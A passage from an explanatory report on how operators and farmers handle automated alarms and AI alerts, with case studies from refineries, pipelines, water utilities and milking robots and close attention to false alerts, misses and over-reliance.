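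Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists control screens that gave no proper overview of the process, poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Operators had hours to decide to shut it down, so the flood of alarms in the last few minutes can explain only part of what went wrong.

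### Enbridge: true alarms explained away

An Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, while operators in Edmonton, Canada, were finishing a planned shutdown. PHMSA (2012), the US pipeline regulator, states that the control room received multiple alarms as soon as the pipe failed. Staff had time to think about the alarms but attributed them to column separation, a pocket of vapour that can form when pressure in the line drops. Column separation can resemble a leak on the instruments because both involve low pressure and missing oil.

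Operators then tried to fill the supposed gap by pumping in more oil. InsideClimate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that they restarted the line at 4 a.m. for an hour, and again at 7:10 a.m. for at least 45 minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Marshall, Michigan* (2012), estimates that 843,444 gallons (about 3.2 million litres) of oil escaped. The two restarts accounted for 81% of it. The control room learned of the rupture only at 11:17 a.m., when someone called its emergency line, according to the National Energy Board, then Canada's pipeline regulator.

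Enbridge had made almost the same mistake before. The Tyee (2012), a Canadian news site, quotes the NTSB's account of a rupture in Minnesota in March 1991, when operators at the same control centre blamed column separation and instrument error and kept pumping for more than an hour. In response, Enbridge required operators to shut the line down if they could not resolve a problem within ten minutes. In 2010 staff had both the alarms and this rule, but still restarted the line twice.

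The operators' first guess was reasonable, because a shutdown changes the pressure throughout a pipeline, and column separation was probably a much more common cause of such alarms than a rupture. Their serious error was to keep that explanation after it had failed a test. Suppose, with invented figures, that one such episode in 200 is a rupture, and that pumping for an hour clears 95% of column separations but never appears to clear a rupture. After one failed attempt, the chance of a rupture rises from 0.5% to about 9%. After a second, it is about 67% if the attempts are independent. If a spill costs 1,000 times as much as keeping the line shut until someone has inspected it, operators should keep it shut whenever the chance of a rupture is above about 0.1%, so on these figures even the first restart was a mistake.

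The accident is evidence of too little compliance, but it provides almost no evidence about reliance on silence. It also counts against the belief that a person with the final say will catch what a machine cannot, because the instruments had detected the problem and the people overrode them. A lock that prevented any restart until a crew had inspected the line could have kept most of the oil in the pipe, although it would also have caused delays after harmless column separations.

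### Four kinds of support in a simulated plant

An accident happens only once, so nobody can tell how the same people would have done with better alarms or advice. Researchers in Turin and Dublin compared several kinds of support in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 different alarms (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025, *Managing the unexpected*). The study had 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in four groups of 23. The analysis covered 87 of them because some data were lost.

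The first group had a plain alarm list and paper procedures. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had its procedures on screen, and the fourth also had an AI adviser. After an hour's training, everyone faced the same three faults. In the first, which was the easiest, a pressure controller on the methanol tank failed and the participant had to set the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself failed and the backup was slow to start. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms and put the reactor at risk of overheating. The participant had to keep the reactor running safely for 18 minutes until a colleague in the field could fix the fault.

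The adviser used a model of the plant's physics to look for contradictions, such as a low nitrogen flow when the automatic setting should have kept it high. It forecast the next ten minutes and recommended specific steps, for instance switching to manual control and setting the flow to 5.6 cubic metres an hour. It went further than a strict alert-only system by recommending actions, but the participant still had to carry them out.

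In the two simpler scenarios, people with the adviser switched to manual control sooner and restored the pressure faster than people who had only on-screen procedures. In the second scenario, their runs also ended with less serious consequences. However, the share of runs that ended in error did not differ significantly in any scenario. The first scenario was so easy that almost everyone succeeded, which left little room for improvement.

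The adviser had no clear benefit during the alarm flood. Participants with prioritised alarms made fewer errors than those with the plain list (*p* = 0.034), which suggests that sorting the alarms helped more than adding advice. But the researchers ran about 30 tests for that comparison alone, and one or two of them would normally reach this level by chance.

Amazu and colleagues also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the flood, and the models gave conflicting results about the adviser.

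| Support during the alarm flood | Success, Bayesian network | Success, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Plain alarm list, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| The same, with AI adviser | 31% | 45% |

The regression appears to treat the groups as a scale from 1 to 4, with the same coefficient for each step up. That pushes its estimates towards steady improvement, whatever happened in the middle groups. The Bayesian network lacks this restriction, but with only 21 to 23 people in a group, its estimates are uncertain too. Neither model is good evidence that the adviser helped or harmed people in the flood.

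### Faster, but less aware of the plant

The same researchers examined workload and awareness in 48 participants, 25 with the adviser and 23 without. They paused each scenario to ask participants about the plant's current state and what they expected to happen next. Participants with the adviser scored lower on these questions, but the two groups' ratings of their own awareness afterwards did not differ significantly. If both results are right, people with the adviser knew less about the plant without realising it.

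People with the adviser reported less frustration, but their overall workload scores were not significantly lower. Their heart rates were somewhat lower, but this result was borderline and came from 31 people.

The researchers suspect over-reliance. Working through a full procedure takes longer but requires the operator to look at more of the plant, while an operator following a short list of steps can fix the fault without understanding it. Over-reliance is a plausible explanation, and it would matter most when the advice was wrong. The experiment could not test that, because it was designed to compare kinds of support and included no deliberately wrong advice. Knowing less about the rest of the plant may be harmless when the fault is simple and the fix works.

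Over-reliance was not universal. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that, according to observers, several participants did not notice the adviser's suggestions at first. Many preferred the written procedures, and some turned to the adviser only when they saw they were running out of time. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and gave up on the adviser. Others followed the adviser but skipped a crucial step.

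In the third scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others, but none of them managed to do so during the alarm flood. People feel compelled to respond to a sounding alarm, even when they have permission to ignore it. This suggests that a message identifying the most important alarm will not help control room operators much unless the display also quietens the others.

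### Predicting an operator's mistakes

Amazu and colleagues asked whether a plant could identify an operator in difficulty from data it already records, such as the number of alarms, how many the operator acknowledges and how many screens they open. Eye trackers and brain sensors can provide similar information, but few people would want to wear them for a whole shift.

The Bayesian network correctly classified 89.5% of runs as successes or errors. About 28% of the runs in the test data were errors, so a model that always predicted success would have been right about 72% of the time. The network found 78% of the errors, and 84% of its error predictions were correct. The number of alarms was the best predictor, followed by the scenario. How quickly participants first switched to manual control had no predictive value, so reaction time may be a poor basis for judging operators.

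Part of this success comes from information that was available only after the run, such as the total number of alarms, which rises when an operator mishandles a fault. In the alarm-flood scenario, "response time" was how long the participant had kept the temperature under control, which is close to measuring the outcome itself. To be useful in a control room, the model would have to work from the first few minutes of data. When the researchers added questionnaire answers, self-rated awareness and workload became strong predictors, but participants gave those ratings after the scenario, when they may already have known that they had failed.

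Errors would also be much rarer in a real plant than in a test designed to cause them. If operators mishandled one alarm in 50, only about one in five warnings from a model with the same detection and false-alarm rates would be correct. The supervisor who received these warnings would also be using an alert-only system and, like the operators, would have to decide which alerts to believe.

### Factory inspectors and heat maps

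The participants in the formaldehyde plant study were mainly students. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested workers from an electronics factory on a task close to their own jobs. The workers made 9,600 judgements about whether photographed products had defects. An AI system also assessed each product. One group saw only the AI's assessment, while the other also saw a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that had influenced the assessment.

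Workers with heat maps scored 7.7 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective products they rejected and the share of sound ones they accepted. In a second experiment, radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays scored 4.7 points higher with heat maps. In both experiments, the comparison group also had help from the AI, so these figures measure only what the heat maps added.

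This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can help professionals use an AI system's output more selectively. The benefit probably depends on how easy the explanation is to check. A heat map marks a spot on the product, where the inspector can often tell a crack from a reflection at a glance. To check the explanation of a bearing alert, a technician has to look at a vibration trend, a maintenance record and perhaps the pump itself, so the benefit may not carry over. An explanation is also likely to help less with a defect that the system has missed, because there may be nothing marked where the inspector needs to look.

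The inspectors in the experiment judged every product, including those the AI did not flag, so they could catch defects it missed. Factories that install AI to save labour may show inspectors only the products it flags. Suppose a line makes 10,000 circuit boards a day, 50 of them defective, and the software detects 95% of the defective ones. Two or three defective boards a day would then leave the factory without an inspector seeing them, however good the heat maps were.

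## Water and sewer networks

A utility can't look at a buried water main the way a factory inspector can look at a suspect circuit board, so it usually has to infer a burst from flow and pressure readings. Bakker, Vreeburg and colleagues (2014) argue in *Heuristic burst detection method using flow and pressure measurements* that operators have become more distant from the process, which makes failures more likely to go unnoticed. Many networks have only a "flat-line" alarm, which sounds when a reading passes a fixed limit, and utilities often act only after customers complain of low pressure or a flooded street.

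### Comparing readings with a forecast

Suppose a district takes 25 litres of water a second at breakfast and 5 at 3 a.m. A fixed alarm limit has to be above the morning peak, perhaps at 35, so a burst that leaks 4 litres a second would never trigger it. A model that predicts 5 litres a second at 3 a.m., give or take 1, would flag a reading of 9 as abnormal. At breakfast, when normal flow might vary by 4 litres a second, the model could easily miss the same burst.

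Mounce, Boxall and Machell (2010) tested a burst detector in *Development and Verification of an Online Artificial Intelligence System for Detection*. Its neural network learns from past flows and predicts a range of likely values with their probabilities. A set of rules then compares recent readings with that range and attaches a confidence level and an estimated size to each alert. *Automated Detection of Pipe Bursts and Other Events in Water Distribution* describes a similar method that first removes noise from the signal and forecasts pressure as well as flow.

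In sewers, the software monitors the pumps and the wet well, the chamber where sewage collects before a pump lifts it onward. A pump that takes longer than usual to empty the well may be worn or partly blocked. Contamination is harder to detect because ordinary sensors don't identify poisons, so the software checks for unusual changes in measurements such as chlorine, acidity and organic carbon.

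All these methods detect departures from a forecast, and many departures are harmless. On a public holiday people get up later, so the morning peak arrives late. A factory that fills a tank at night can raise the inflow much as a burst would, and heavy rain fills a wet well even if the pump is working properly. Designers can add calendars, rainfall data and lists of large customers, but these adjustments can also hide faults. A blockage that forms during a storm may be missed because the forecast already allows for a high water level. If a model keeps retraining on recent data, a slowly growing leak may become part of its forecast.

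### Burst alerts in a British network

In a two-month trial, Mounce and colleagues ran their detector on 144 districts alongside the existing flat-line alarms. Repair records or customer contacts confirmed that 44% of the alerts were bursts. Another 32% came from unusual short-term demand, 9% matched known industrial events, and 15% were "ghosts" with no explanation. Some alerts came before the control room learned of the problem from an alarm or a customer.

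These percentages describe only the alerts, so they do not show how many bursts the detector missed. A six-month test that Mounce's group published in 2011 did count misses, and its results were much worse. The system detected 7 of 18 reported bursts, and 39 of its 46 alerts did not relate to an actual burst. The count of misses leaves out any bursts that nobody reported.

### Contamination warnings in Cincinnati

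After 2001, US officials worried that someone might poison a city's drinking water, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up pilot warning systems. Five utilities took part, according to EPA's *Case Studies about Water Quality Surveillance and Response Systems*. EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014), which evaluates the Cincinnati pilot, is unusually informative because it covers false alerts, misses and how staff responded.

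From January 2008 to June 2010, software called CANARY analysed data from 15 monitoring stations in the network. When it found an anomaly, a workstation in the control room gave a visible and audible alert. The operator started the investigation and called in a chemist if necessary. Staff recorded the cause on a checklist. If they had not, the evaluators worked out the cause from the data.

| Cause of alert | Alerts | Share |
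|---|---|---|
| Software bugs and wrong settings | 641 | 32.4% |
| Normal variation in the water | 620 | 31.4% |
| Faults in station equipment | 358 | 18.1% |
| Communication failures | 261 | 13.2% |
| Mistakes during maintenance | 36 | 1.8% |
| Real change in water quality | 61 | 3.1% |

No contamination occurred, and the 61 valid alerts came from events such as burst mains, pipe work and changes at the treatment plant. About two-thirds of all alerts came from the monitoring system itself, so a better model of water quality would not have prevented them.

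To count what CANARY missed, reviewers searched the data from the whole period and identified 49 real incidents of unusual water quality. CANARY had detected 34 of them (69%), including both burst mains and all four cases of pipe work. EPA acknowledges that both the reviewers and the software probably missed incidents too small to stand out from normal variation, so the true detection rate was probably lower.

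EPA also simulated 2,015 contamination attacks. In 1,278 of them, the contaminant never reached a station at a detectable concentration, although many of these attacks affected only isolated parts of the network. CANARY gave an alert in 643 of the other 737, which is 87% of the attacks its sensors could have registered but only 32% of all attacks. The sensors would have reacted to one toxic chemical only at about 30 times the concentration at which drinking a litre of water has a 10% chance of killing an adult.

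The station with the most false alerts was also the worst at detecting simulated attacks. It received a changing mixture of water from two treatment plants and several tanks, and it lacked two of the sensors that most other stations had. In real operation, it produced 220 false alerts and no valid ones. In the simulations, it gave an alert in only 39 of the 250 cases where it should have.

The absence of alerts was even less informative when CANARY was not running. It was unavailable for 3,795 hours, or more than five months, mainly for maintenance and troubleshooting. In some months it produced no alerts for this reason, and an operator who judged water quality by the number of alerts would have rated those months the best of the pilot.

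### The cost of fewer false alerts

Alerts fell from 154 in the first month to 19 in the last as engineers fixed the sensors and software. EPA later reran the data with the final settings, which cut false alerts from 1,916 to 770 but also cut valid ones from 61 to 39. The rerun included periods when CANARY had been off, so these figures probably understate both reductions.

Whether this trade-off was worthwhile depended on the station. At two stations, the new settings removed 224 false alerts but lost three valid ones. At two others, they produced far fewer false alerts and caught an anomaly that the old settings had missed. A network-wide average would hide these differences.

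Staff needed a median of 4.5 minutes to investigate a real-time alert, but none of these alerts led to the full response. Full investigations in drills and exercises took about two to three hours. In the first drill, the operator noticed the alert within two minutes and called a chemist a minute later. The chemist took another 22 minutes to decide that the alert was valid, and a technician reported from the station almost two hours after the alert. The operator had to recognise the alert quickly, but other people made most of the judgements.

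By the end of the pilot, staff followed the investigation procedures for 97% of alerts on average. This is encouraging, because a simple cry-wolf effect would have made staff less likely to investigate after so many false alerts. However, by then the alerts were fewer and quick to check, and staff knew that EPA was evaluating the system.

### Pump alerts at Southern Water

Southern Water, in the south of England, used to monitor its sewer pumping stations with fixed level alarms. Heavy rain could set off dozens at once, and staff sometimes noticed a critical fault only after a pump had failed. The company now uses software from StormHarvester that learns how each station normally behaves and adjusts for local rainfall. Smart Water Magazine's *Turning an alarm flood into actionable alerts*, a promotional account, says about 88% of the software's alerts now identify a verified problem.

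In one case, the software reported that a pump was running for longer than normal. A crew went to the site and found a damaged impeller and a blockage of rags and a brick. Inspecting the pump itself is a much stronger check than looking at the screen again.

The article's 88% "hit rate" is the share of alerts that were real (the positive predictive value), so it does not show what share of pump faults the software detects. If 100 pumps developed faults and 44 of the software's 50 alerts were real, the figure would be 88% even though 56 faults went undetected. The article does not report how many faults the software missed, although it says the alerts catch subtle faults that the old alarms did not.

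The three deployments also use different definitions of a real alert.

| System | Alerts counted as real | What "real" meant | How misses were counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounce and colleagues, two-month trial | 44% | A confirmed burst | No count in the results above |
| EPA, Cincinnati | 3.1% | Any verified change in water quality | Reviewers searched all the data |
| Southern Water | 88% | A verified, actionable problem | No count in the article |

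A utility cannot choose between products by comparing their published accuracy, because the figures depend on which events are counted. Mounce and colleagues would have reported 85% if, under a definition as broad as EPA's, they had also counted unusual demand and industrial events, and EPA would have reported zero if it had counted only contamination.

Operators at Southern Water "grew to trust" the alerts, according to Smart Water Magazine. This trust probably made them more willing to act on alerts, since they had good reason to doubt the old alarms. It is unknown whether they also began to assume that a station was fine if it had sent no alert. The article presents the trust as a benefit and does not mention checks on stations that had sent no alert.

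Similar systems are spreading. *iDMA*, by Barber, Ahearne and Nicol, describes software at SES Water, also in southern England, that compares readings from over 1,000 sensors with forecasts and sends alarms to a 24-hour control room. Water Online's *UK Utilities Support Burst Rising Mains Detection Initiative* reports that the monitoring company Samotics worked with Yorkshire Water and Southern Water to detect bursts in rising mains, the pressurised pipes that carry sewage uphill.

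### Northumbrian Water's Smart Alarm Management

As utilities add sensors, the same few people have to handle more alarms. At Northumbrian Water, in north-east England, each control-room operator handles about 45 alarms an hour, with peaks of 200, according to Softwire's *Reducing alarm overload in water networks with AI and machine learning*. Softwire, which is developing software to reduce this load, puts the recommended maximum at 30 an hour. The load is more than double what the same two-person team handled over 20 years ago.

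An operator who receives 45 alarms an hour has 80 seconds for each. At the peak rate, the operator has 18 seconds, which is hardly enough to read the alarm and open a trend chart. Even the recommended rate of 30 alarms an hour is five times the process-industry target of one every ten minutes.

The new software, Smart Alarm Management (SAM), would use machine learning to group alarms by root cause and rank them by importance. An event that now produces 20 alarms could appear as a single item. Generative AI would then collect relevant information from other data and recommend what to do. Recommending actions goes beyond a strict alert-only system, but a person would still decide whether to send a crew.

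Grouping alarms reduced their number by 75% in a proof of concept on Northumbrian Water's data. If the reduction were constant, an operator would receive about 11 items in a normal hour and 50 at the peak. The work would probably fall by less than 75%, because a group of 20 alarms takes longer to check than a single alarm. Softwire does not report how often the grouping was wrong, which matters at least as much as the reduction.

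On 19 May 2026, Northumbrian Water announced in *Innovation continues to thrive in the North East* that SAM had won funding from a competition run by Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales. Northumbrian Water puts the award at £1.6 million, while Softwire puts it at £1.7 million. Anglian Water, Wessex Water and EEMUA, the engineering association behind a leading alarm guide, are also partners.

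The project launched in July 2026. One part is building the software, and the other is writing alarm management guidelines based on oil and gas industry standards. By 3 November, the software team had completed its architectural designs and a plan for developing the AI, according to Water Online's *Ofwat-Funded Smart Alarm Project Hits Key Milestones*. SAM was therefore still at the design stage, and its effect on operators was unknown.

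The guidelines could be as useful as the software. If they lead utilities to remove alarms that need no response, there will be fewer alarms for the AI to sort and for the operator to miss.

### What happens at the bottom of the list

Suppose 200 alarms arrive in an hour, six of them are urgent, and the operator can deal with 30. An operator who picked alarms at random would find about one of the six. If a ranking put four of the six in the top 30, the operator would find those four. That would be a large improvement, even though the operator would miss the other two.

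The two buried alarms would rank higher or lower depending on what else was happening. The same pump fault might be fifth on the list on a quiet night and get attention within minutes, but sixtieth during a storm. Ranking therefore works like a threshold that rises when the network is busy, even though no one decided to raise it. A manager who tested the ranking only on ordinary days would not see this effect.

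Ranking may also lead operators to assume that the alarms they haven't read can wait, whereas with an unsorted list they know that any of those alarms could be urgent. Similarly, some mammogram readers may have treated unmarked images as healthy. The operators' assumption is usually correct, which makes it hard to unlearn.

Retraining may not correct the ranking model's mistakes either. If the model is trained on which alarms operators investigated, it will treat low-ranked alarms as unimportant because nobody looked at them. A customer's call would eventually reveal a low-ranked burst, but somebody would have to link the call to the earlier alarm and correct the training data.

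Grouping alarms by time alone would have combined many unrelated problems in Cincinnati. EPA found 214 clusters of alerts from two or more stations within 24 hours, but only four reflected a single real event. In 169 clusters, water could not have flowed between the stations that sent the alerts. A map of the pipes would have ruled out most of the false clusters, so SAM's accuracy is likely to depend on how well it represents the network.

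### Richmond, January 2025

At about 5:45 a.m. on 6 January 2025, the water treatment plant in Richmond, Virginia, lost power during a winter storm. A switch that should have connected a backup supply failed, and the plant had no power for about 80 minutes. The backup batteries for the valves that stop water flowing through the filters also failed, so water kept flowing by gravity and flooded the underground equipment rooms. That afternoon the city told residents to boil their water, and it lifted the advice on 11 January.

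The Virginia Department of Health's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025), written by the engineering firm SEH, lists 24 factors that contributed to the crisis. Two of them are that alarms from the electrical switchgear no longer reached the control room and that the plant's monitoring and control system showed incorrect data until midnight.

However, neither problem is among the seven critical failures the investigators identified. They name the city's failure to test the battery system as the cause of the crisis. Working alarms might have helped staff respond sooner, but staff would still have had to stop the water without backup power for the valves, which they could not close by hand once the filter gallery flooded.

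The investigators also describe "institutional complacency", which *Report finds staff complacency behind Richmond water outage* (Copeland, 2025) presents as a failing of the staff. This is very different from automation complacency. Operators told SEH that they knew the batteries did not work, according to the local television station WTVR (2025), so a reassuring display had not misled them about this. They had worked around known defects for so long that the defects seemed normal. Better alerts would not fix that, because the operators already knew what an alert about the batteries would have shown.

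### Complacency among water operators

Neither the field trials nor the Richmond investigation measured automation complacency in water operators. Cincinnati's 97% is the closest figure, but it measures how staff responded to alerts, not how often they checked the network when there was no alert.

A utility could measure how often operators check each district by using control-room software to record which districts they open. Researchers could then compare the records from before and after a burst detector was installed. A fall in checking would not by itself prove complacency, but the evidence for it would be much stronger if operators also took longer to find the bursts that the detector missed.

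### From advice to control

The Richmond case is a good argument for letting machines act. The water rose quickly, and staff could not have reached the valves even if they had received an alert. SEH recommends that the control system close all the relevant filter valves when the power fails, and that the backup generators take over automatically. It also recommends more automation in general.

This is not an argument for AI agents that change settings, though. Closing a valve after a power failure follows a fixed rule with a clear trigger, and engineers can test it by cutting the power. An AI agent would act on an estimate that something is probably wrong. In Cincinnati, CANARY gave about two alerts a day, and none involved contamination. An agent that closed valves after each alert would have repeatedly disrupted the supply for no benefit.

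The case for automatic action is stronger where alerts are usually right and the action is inexpensive and easy to reverse, such as switching to a standby pump. But frequent automatic switching could hide a deteriorating pump from the people who should repair it. The British systems described above, including SAM, leave the action to people. Northumbrian Water says SAM will recommend what to do. In the EU, a utility considering more automatic control would also have to check whether the system counts as a high-risk safety component.

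EEMUA's alarm seminar in March 2026 had one session on alarms in the water industry and another on how automation affects what control-room operators notice and do. For many faults, letting the software control equipment would add little to an alert. With that control, Southern Water's software could have switched off the affected pump, but someone would still have had to remove the brick.

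## Farms

A farm has no control room, and alerts from milking robots, cow collars and barn fans usually all go to one person, who may be busy with another job or asleep. A farmer can inspect an animal much more easily than a water utility can inspect a buried pipe. But *Sensors and Clinical Mastitis* (Hogeveen, Kamphuis and colleagues, 2010) describes finding and checking each cow on a farm with a milking robot as annoying work.

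EU law requires producers to examine milk at every milking, with their own senses or by an equivalent method (Bausewein, Mansfeld et al., 2022, *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis*). In a robot barn the sensors do this, so the absence of an alert replaces a check that a person used to make. The robot also has to decide by itself whether to keep abnormal milk out of the tank, but it only alerts the farmer about the cow.

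### What the robot measures

The most common mastitis sensor measures the milk's conductivity, which rises when infection damages the barrier between blood and milk. Temperature and fat content also affect the reading, so a single high value is weak evidence of mastitis. Many milking robots measure each quarter of the udder separately, because one infected quarter stands out against the other three.

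Other sensors measure the milk's colour, count its cells (mostly white blood cells that fight the infection), or detect an enzyme that rises with inflammation. Hogeveen and colleagues found that models using several sensors generally did better than those using one, although adding colour to conductivity improved them little.

Each manufacturer turns these readings into alerts differently. When Bausewein and colleagues tested four makes in Bavaria, Lely's default settings flagged a 20% change in conductivity from the last milking or the three-day average, among other signs. Lemmer-Fullwood's flagged an udder quarter that differed by at least 35% from its ten-day average. Farmers could change the thresholds on both, a kind of authority that few control-room operators have. A farmer who is tired of false alarms can therefore set the system to give fewer alerts, but it will then miss more sick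 cows.

### The ISO target in a herd of 100 cows

The international standard for milking robots is ISO's *Automatic milking installations* (2007), which ISO confirmed as current in 2023. For detecting abnormal milk, one annex describes a target of at least 80% sensitivity (the share of abnormal milkings that trigger an alert) and more than 99% specificity (the share of normal milkings that do not). The contents list at Standards.ie labels the annex "informative", so the target is guidance, not a requirement.

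A specificity of 99% sounds strict, but a herd produces a lot of milkings. Hogeveen and colleagues put clinical mastitis, the kind with visible signs, at about 4 cases per 10,000 milkings. If 100 cows each visit the robot 2.5 times a day, a detector that only just meets the target would give these results in a year:

| | Number in a year |
|---|---|
| Milkings | 91,250 |
| Cases of clinical mastitis | 37 |
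| Cases detected | 29 |
| Cases missed | 7 |
| False alerts | 912 |

Only about 3% of the alerts would be real, and the system would miss a case about once in every 12,000 times it gave no alert. The workload would still be modest, since checking two or three false alerts a day, at five minutes each, would take the farmer a little over ten minutes.

Actual milking robots produce far more false alerts. Technicians working with Bausewein and colleagues visited 114 farms once each and examined every cow the robots milked. Of the 7,096 cows analyzed, 3.4% had clinical mastitis. The results below are scaled to a herd of 100 with the same share of sick cows.

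| Robot | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sick cows flagged | Sick cows not flagged | Healthy cows flagged | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLaval | 61% | 89% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 10.3 | 17% |
| GEA | 76% | 79% | 2.6 | 0.8 | 20.1 | 11% |
| Lely | 78% | 86% | 2.7 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 17% |
| Lemmer-Fullwood | 68% | 92% | 2.3 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 23% |
| ISO target | 80% | 99% | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 74% |

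None of the four makes reached 80% sensitivity, although the margin of error for three of them included 80%. All four fell well short of 99% specificity. The farmer's list would have 10 to 23 cows on it, at most three of them with clinical mastitis.

Under the same ISO target, 3% of alerts are real in the first table and 74% in the second, and a supplier could honestly quote either figure. They differ because the first calculation counts cases per milking, while the second counts every cow with abnormal milk on the day of the visit, including mild cases and cows that had been ill for some time.

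Suppliers can also make a detector look better by allowing more time between the alert and the illness. In the studies that Hogeveen and colleagues reviewed, this window ranged from the same milking to 17 days, and longer windows generally gave better results. But an alert for an illness that may appear at any time in the next two weeks is not much use to a farmer who checks the cow today. Hogeveen and colleagues recommend a window of no more than 48 hours, and none of the models they reviewed met all their requirements.

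### Which alerts farmers check

A Dutch veterinary student, Klaske Buma, studied what farmers do with these lists. *Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* (2013), by her colleague Henk Hogeveen, describes the results. The researchers visited each of seven farms with Lely robots five times, asked the farmers about that day's alerts, and then examined every cow on the list.

| | Alerts | Clinical mastitis | Subclinical mastitis (no visible signs) | No mastitis |
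|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the farmer | 15 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Not checked | 406 | 29 | 126 | 251 |
| Total | 421 | 39 | 128 | 254 |

The farmers checked only 15 alerts, fewer than 4% of the total, and missed 29 of the 39 clinical cases (74%). But the alerts they checked included ten clinical cases, whereas 15 picked at random would have included one or two. They looked for a worrying change in milk yield, a failed milking, or high conductivity together with clots on the milk filter, a sieve that catches solids from the whole herd's milk. They skipped cows when the filter was clean, the yield was normal or the cow had been on the list before, and sometimes because they had no time.

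The farmers were only partly right to skip repeat alerts. About 5% of these alerts involved clinical mastitis, compared with 13% of new alerts, but 46% involved some form of mastitis, compared with 34% of new ones. The robot kept listing these cows because many of them were infected, while the farmers took the repetition as a reason to stop checking them.

It is hard to say whether the farmers checked too little. Checking every alert would have meant examining about 12 cows a day on each farm, which would take an hour at five minutes a cow. Farmers would have needed about 14 checks to find each clinical case among the unchecked alerts. Hogeveen does not know whether farmers found the missed cases a few days later, whether treatment then worked as well, or how many cows recovered on their own. Nobody can work out the right amount of checking without those facts, and Moray objected to calling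 people complacent when that amount is unknown. The study also covered only a few farms, all near one village, and their owners had to be motivated to take part.

The researchers examined only cows on the alert list, so the 74% excludes sick cows the robot failed to flag. If a robot detects 80% of cases and the farmer finds 26% of those, the farm catches about 21% of all cases promptly. A perfect detector would raise that to 26%, while a farmer who found twice as many of the flagged cases would raise it to 41%.

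Lely itself has drawn attention to this gap. In its presentation *How farmers make 'sense' from sensor data*, de Jong, Hempenius and van der Kamp compared a mastitis model's published sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 99% with the 74% of cases that farmers missed, and asked what goes wrong. They said that how a farmer reads an alert depends partly on whether the cow is in heat, has recently been ill or is due to leave the herd.

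*On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology* (Eckelkamp and Bewley, 2020), a larger American study, found more checking but a similar pattern. It followed 1,171 cows on four Kentucky farms for a year. Leg tags and collars measured steps, lying time and eating time, and a fall of at least 30% from a cow's ten-day average triggered an alert. The farms received 24,012 alerts, or about 16 per farm per day.

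The farmers believed 55% of the alerts and doubted only 8%, but they went to look at the cow for just 21%. The share they checked ranged from 2% on one farm to 45% on another. This suggests that distrust explains little of the neglect. Farmers often thought that a cow's behaviour had changed but still did not go to see her, perhaps because they could not tell from an alert that a cow was lying down less what to do. Alerts about lying time alone made up 41% of the total, and farmers were less likely to act on these than on the others.

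Farmers in Eckelkamp and Bewley's study were more likely to check an alert on days with no more than 20 alerts, when the cow had recently calved, and during the working week. They also became more likely to ignore alerts as the year went on, which fits the cry-wolf effect but could equally mean that the novelty had worn off. Eckelkamp and Bewley recorded whether farmers believed the alerts, so their data don't show how many of the cows were ill.

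### Treating the alert instead of the cow

Farmers can also do too much in response to an alert. In *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System*, Pries, Nankemann and colleagues (2026) tested smaXtec, a commercial system that uses a capsule in the cow's stomach to measure temperature and movement, and AI software to detect signs of mastitis. Staff on nine German farms examined each flagged cow and took milk samples, and the researchers asked about the cow again four days later.

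Forty of 102 alerts (39%) led to a diagnosis of clinical mastitis. When planning the study, the researchers had assumed that about 80% would. The share ranged from none to all of a farm's alerts, though some farms had fewer than ten alerts.

Of the 62 cows that did not develop clinical mastitis, 39 received drugs. Most got only an anti-inflammatory, but seven got antibiotics. All nine farms said they used at least one other test to verify alerts. These treatments look like commission errors, though some may have been reasonable. A cow with a fever from another cause may benefit from an anti-inflammatory, and early treatment may have prevented mastitis in some cows, making correct alerts look false. The study had no untreated comparison group to show whether the treatments helped.

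The timing of the diagnoses also makes it harder for the farmer to judge an alert. Only 21 of the 40 cows had clinical mastitis when staff first examined them, and the other 19 developed it over the next four days. Almost a quarter of the 81 cows that passed the first check therefore became ill. Dismissing an alert because the milk is normal will sometimes be a mistake, though less often than treating every flagged cow. Checking again the next day would avoid some of both errors but take more work.

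Pries and colleagues conclude that an alert should never be the only reason for treatment. The manufacturer keeps the algorithm secret, so neither the researchers nor a farmer who wants to judge an alert can find out why the software flagged a particular cow.

### Heat, lameness and foot rot

Some livestock alerts work much better than mastitis alerts. *Application of precision livestock farming* (Sani, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 151 sensor systems for dairy cows and found the best results for heat, the short period when a cow can conceive. Some systems detected every case with hardly any false alarms, although few studies tested their model on data outside the set used to build it.

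Heat is also much more common. A cow that isn't pregnant comes into heat about every three weeks. If a detector caught 95% of heats and gave a false alarm on 2% of other days, about 70% of its alerts for these cows would be real. The obvious response is to inseminate the cow, and the farmer learns within weeks whether it worked.

Lameness is different because so many cows have it. *Hooves, Sensors, and Signals*, a review of automated detection, gives the usual estimate as 20% to 30% of a herd. Suppose a quarter of the cows are lame and a camera system detects 80% of them, with false alarms for 10% of the others. Then 73% of its alerts are correct, but 7% of the cows it doesn't flag are lame. A farmer therefore has more reason to trust an alert for lameness than for mastitis, but less reason to assume that a cow without an alert is healthy.

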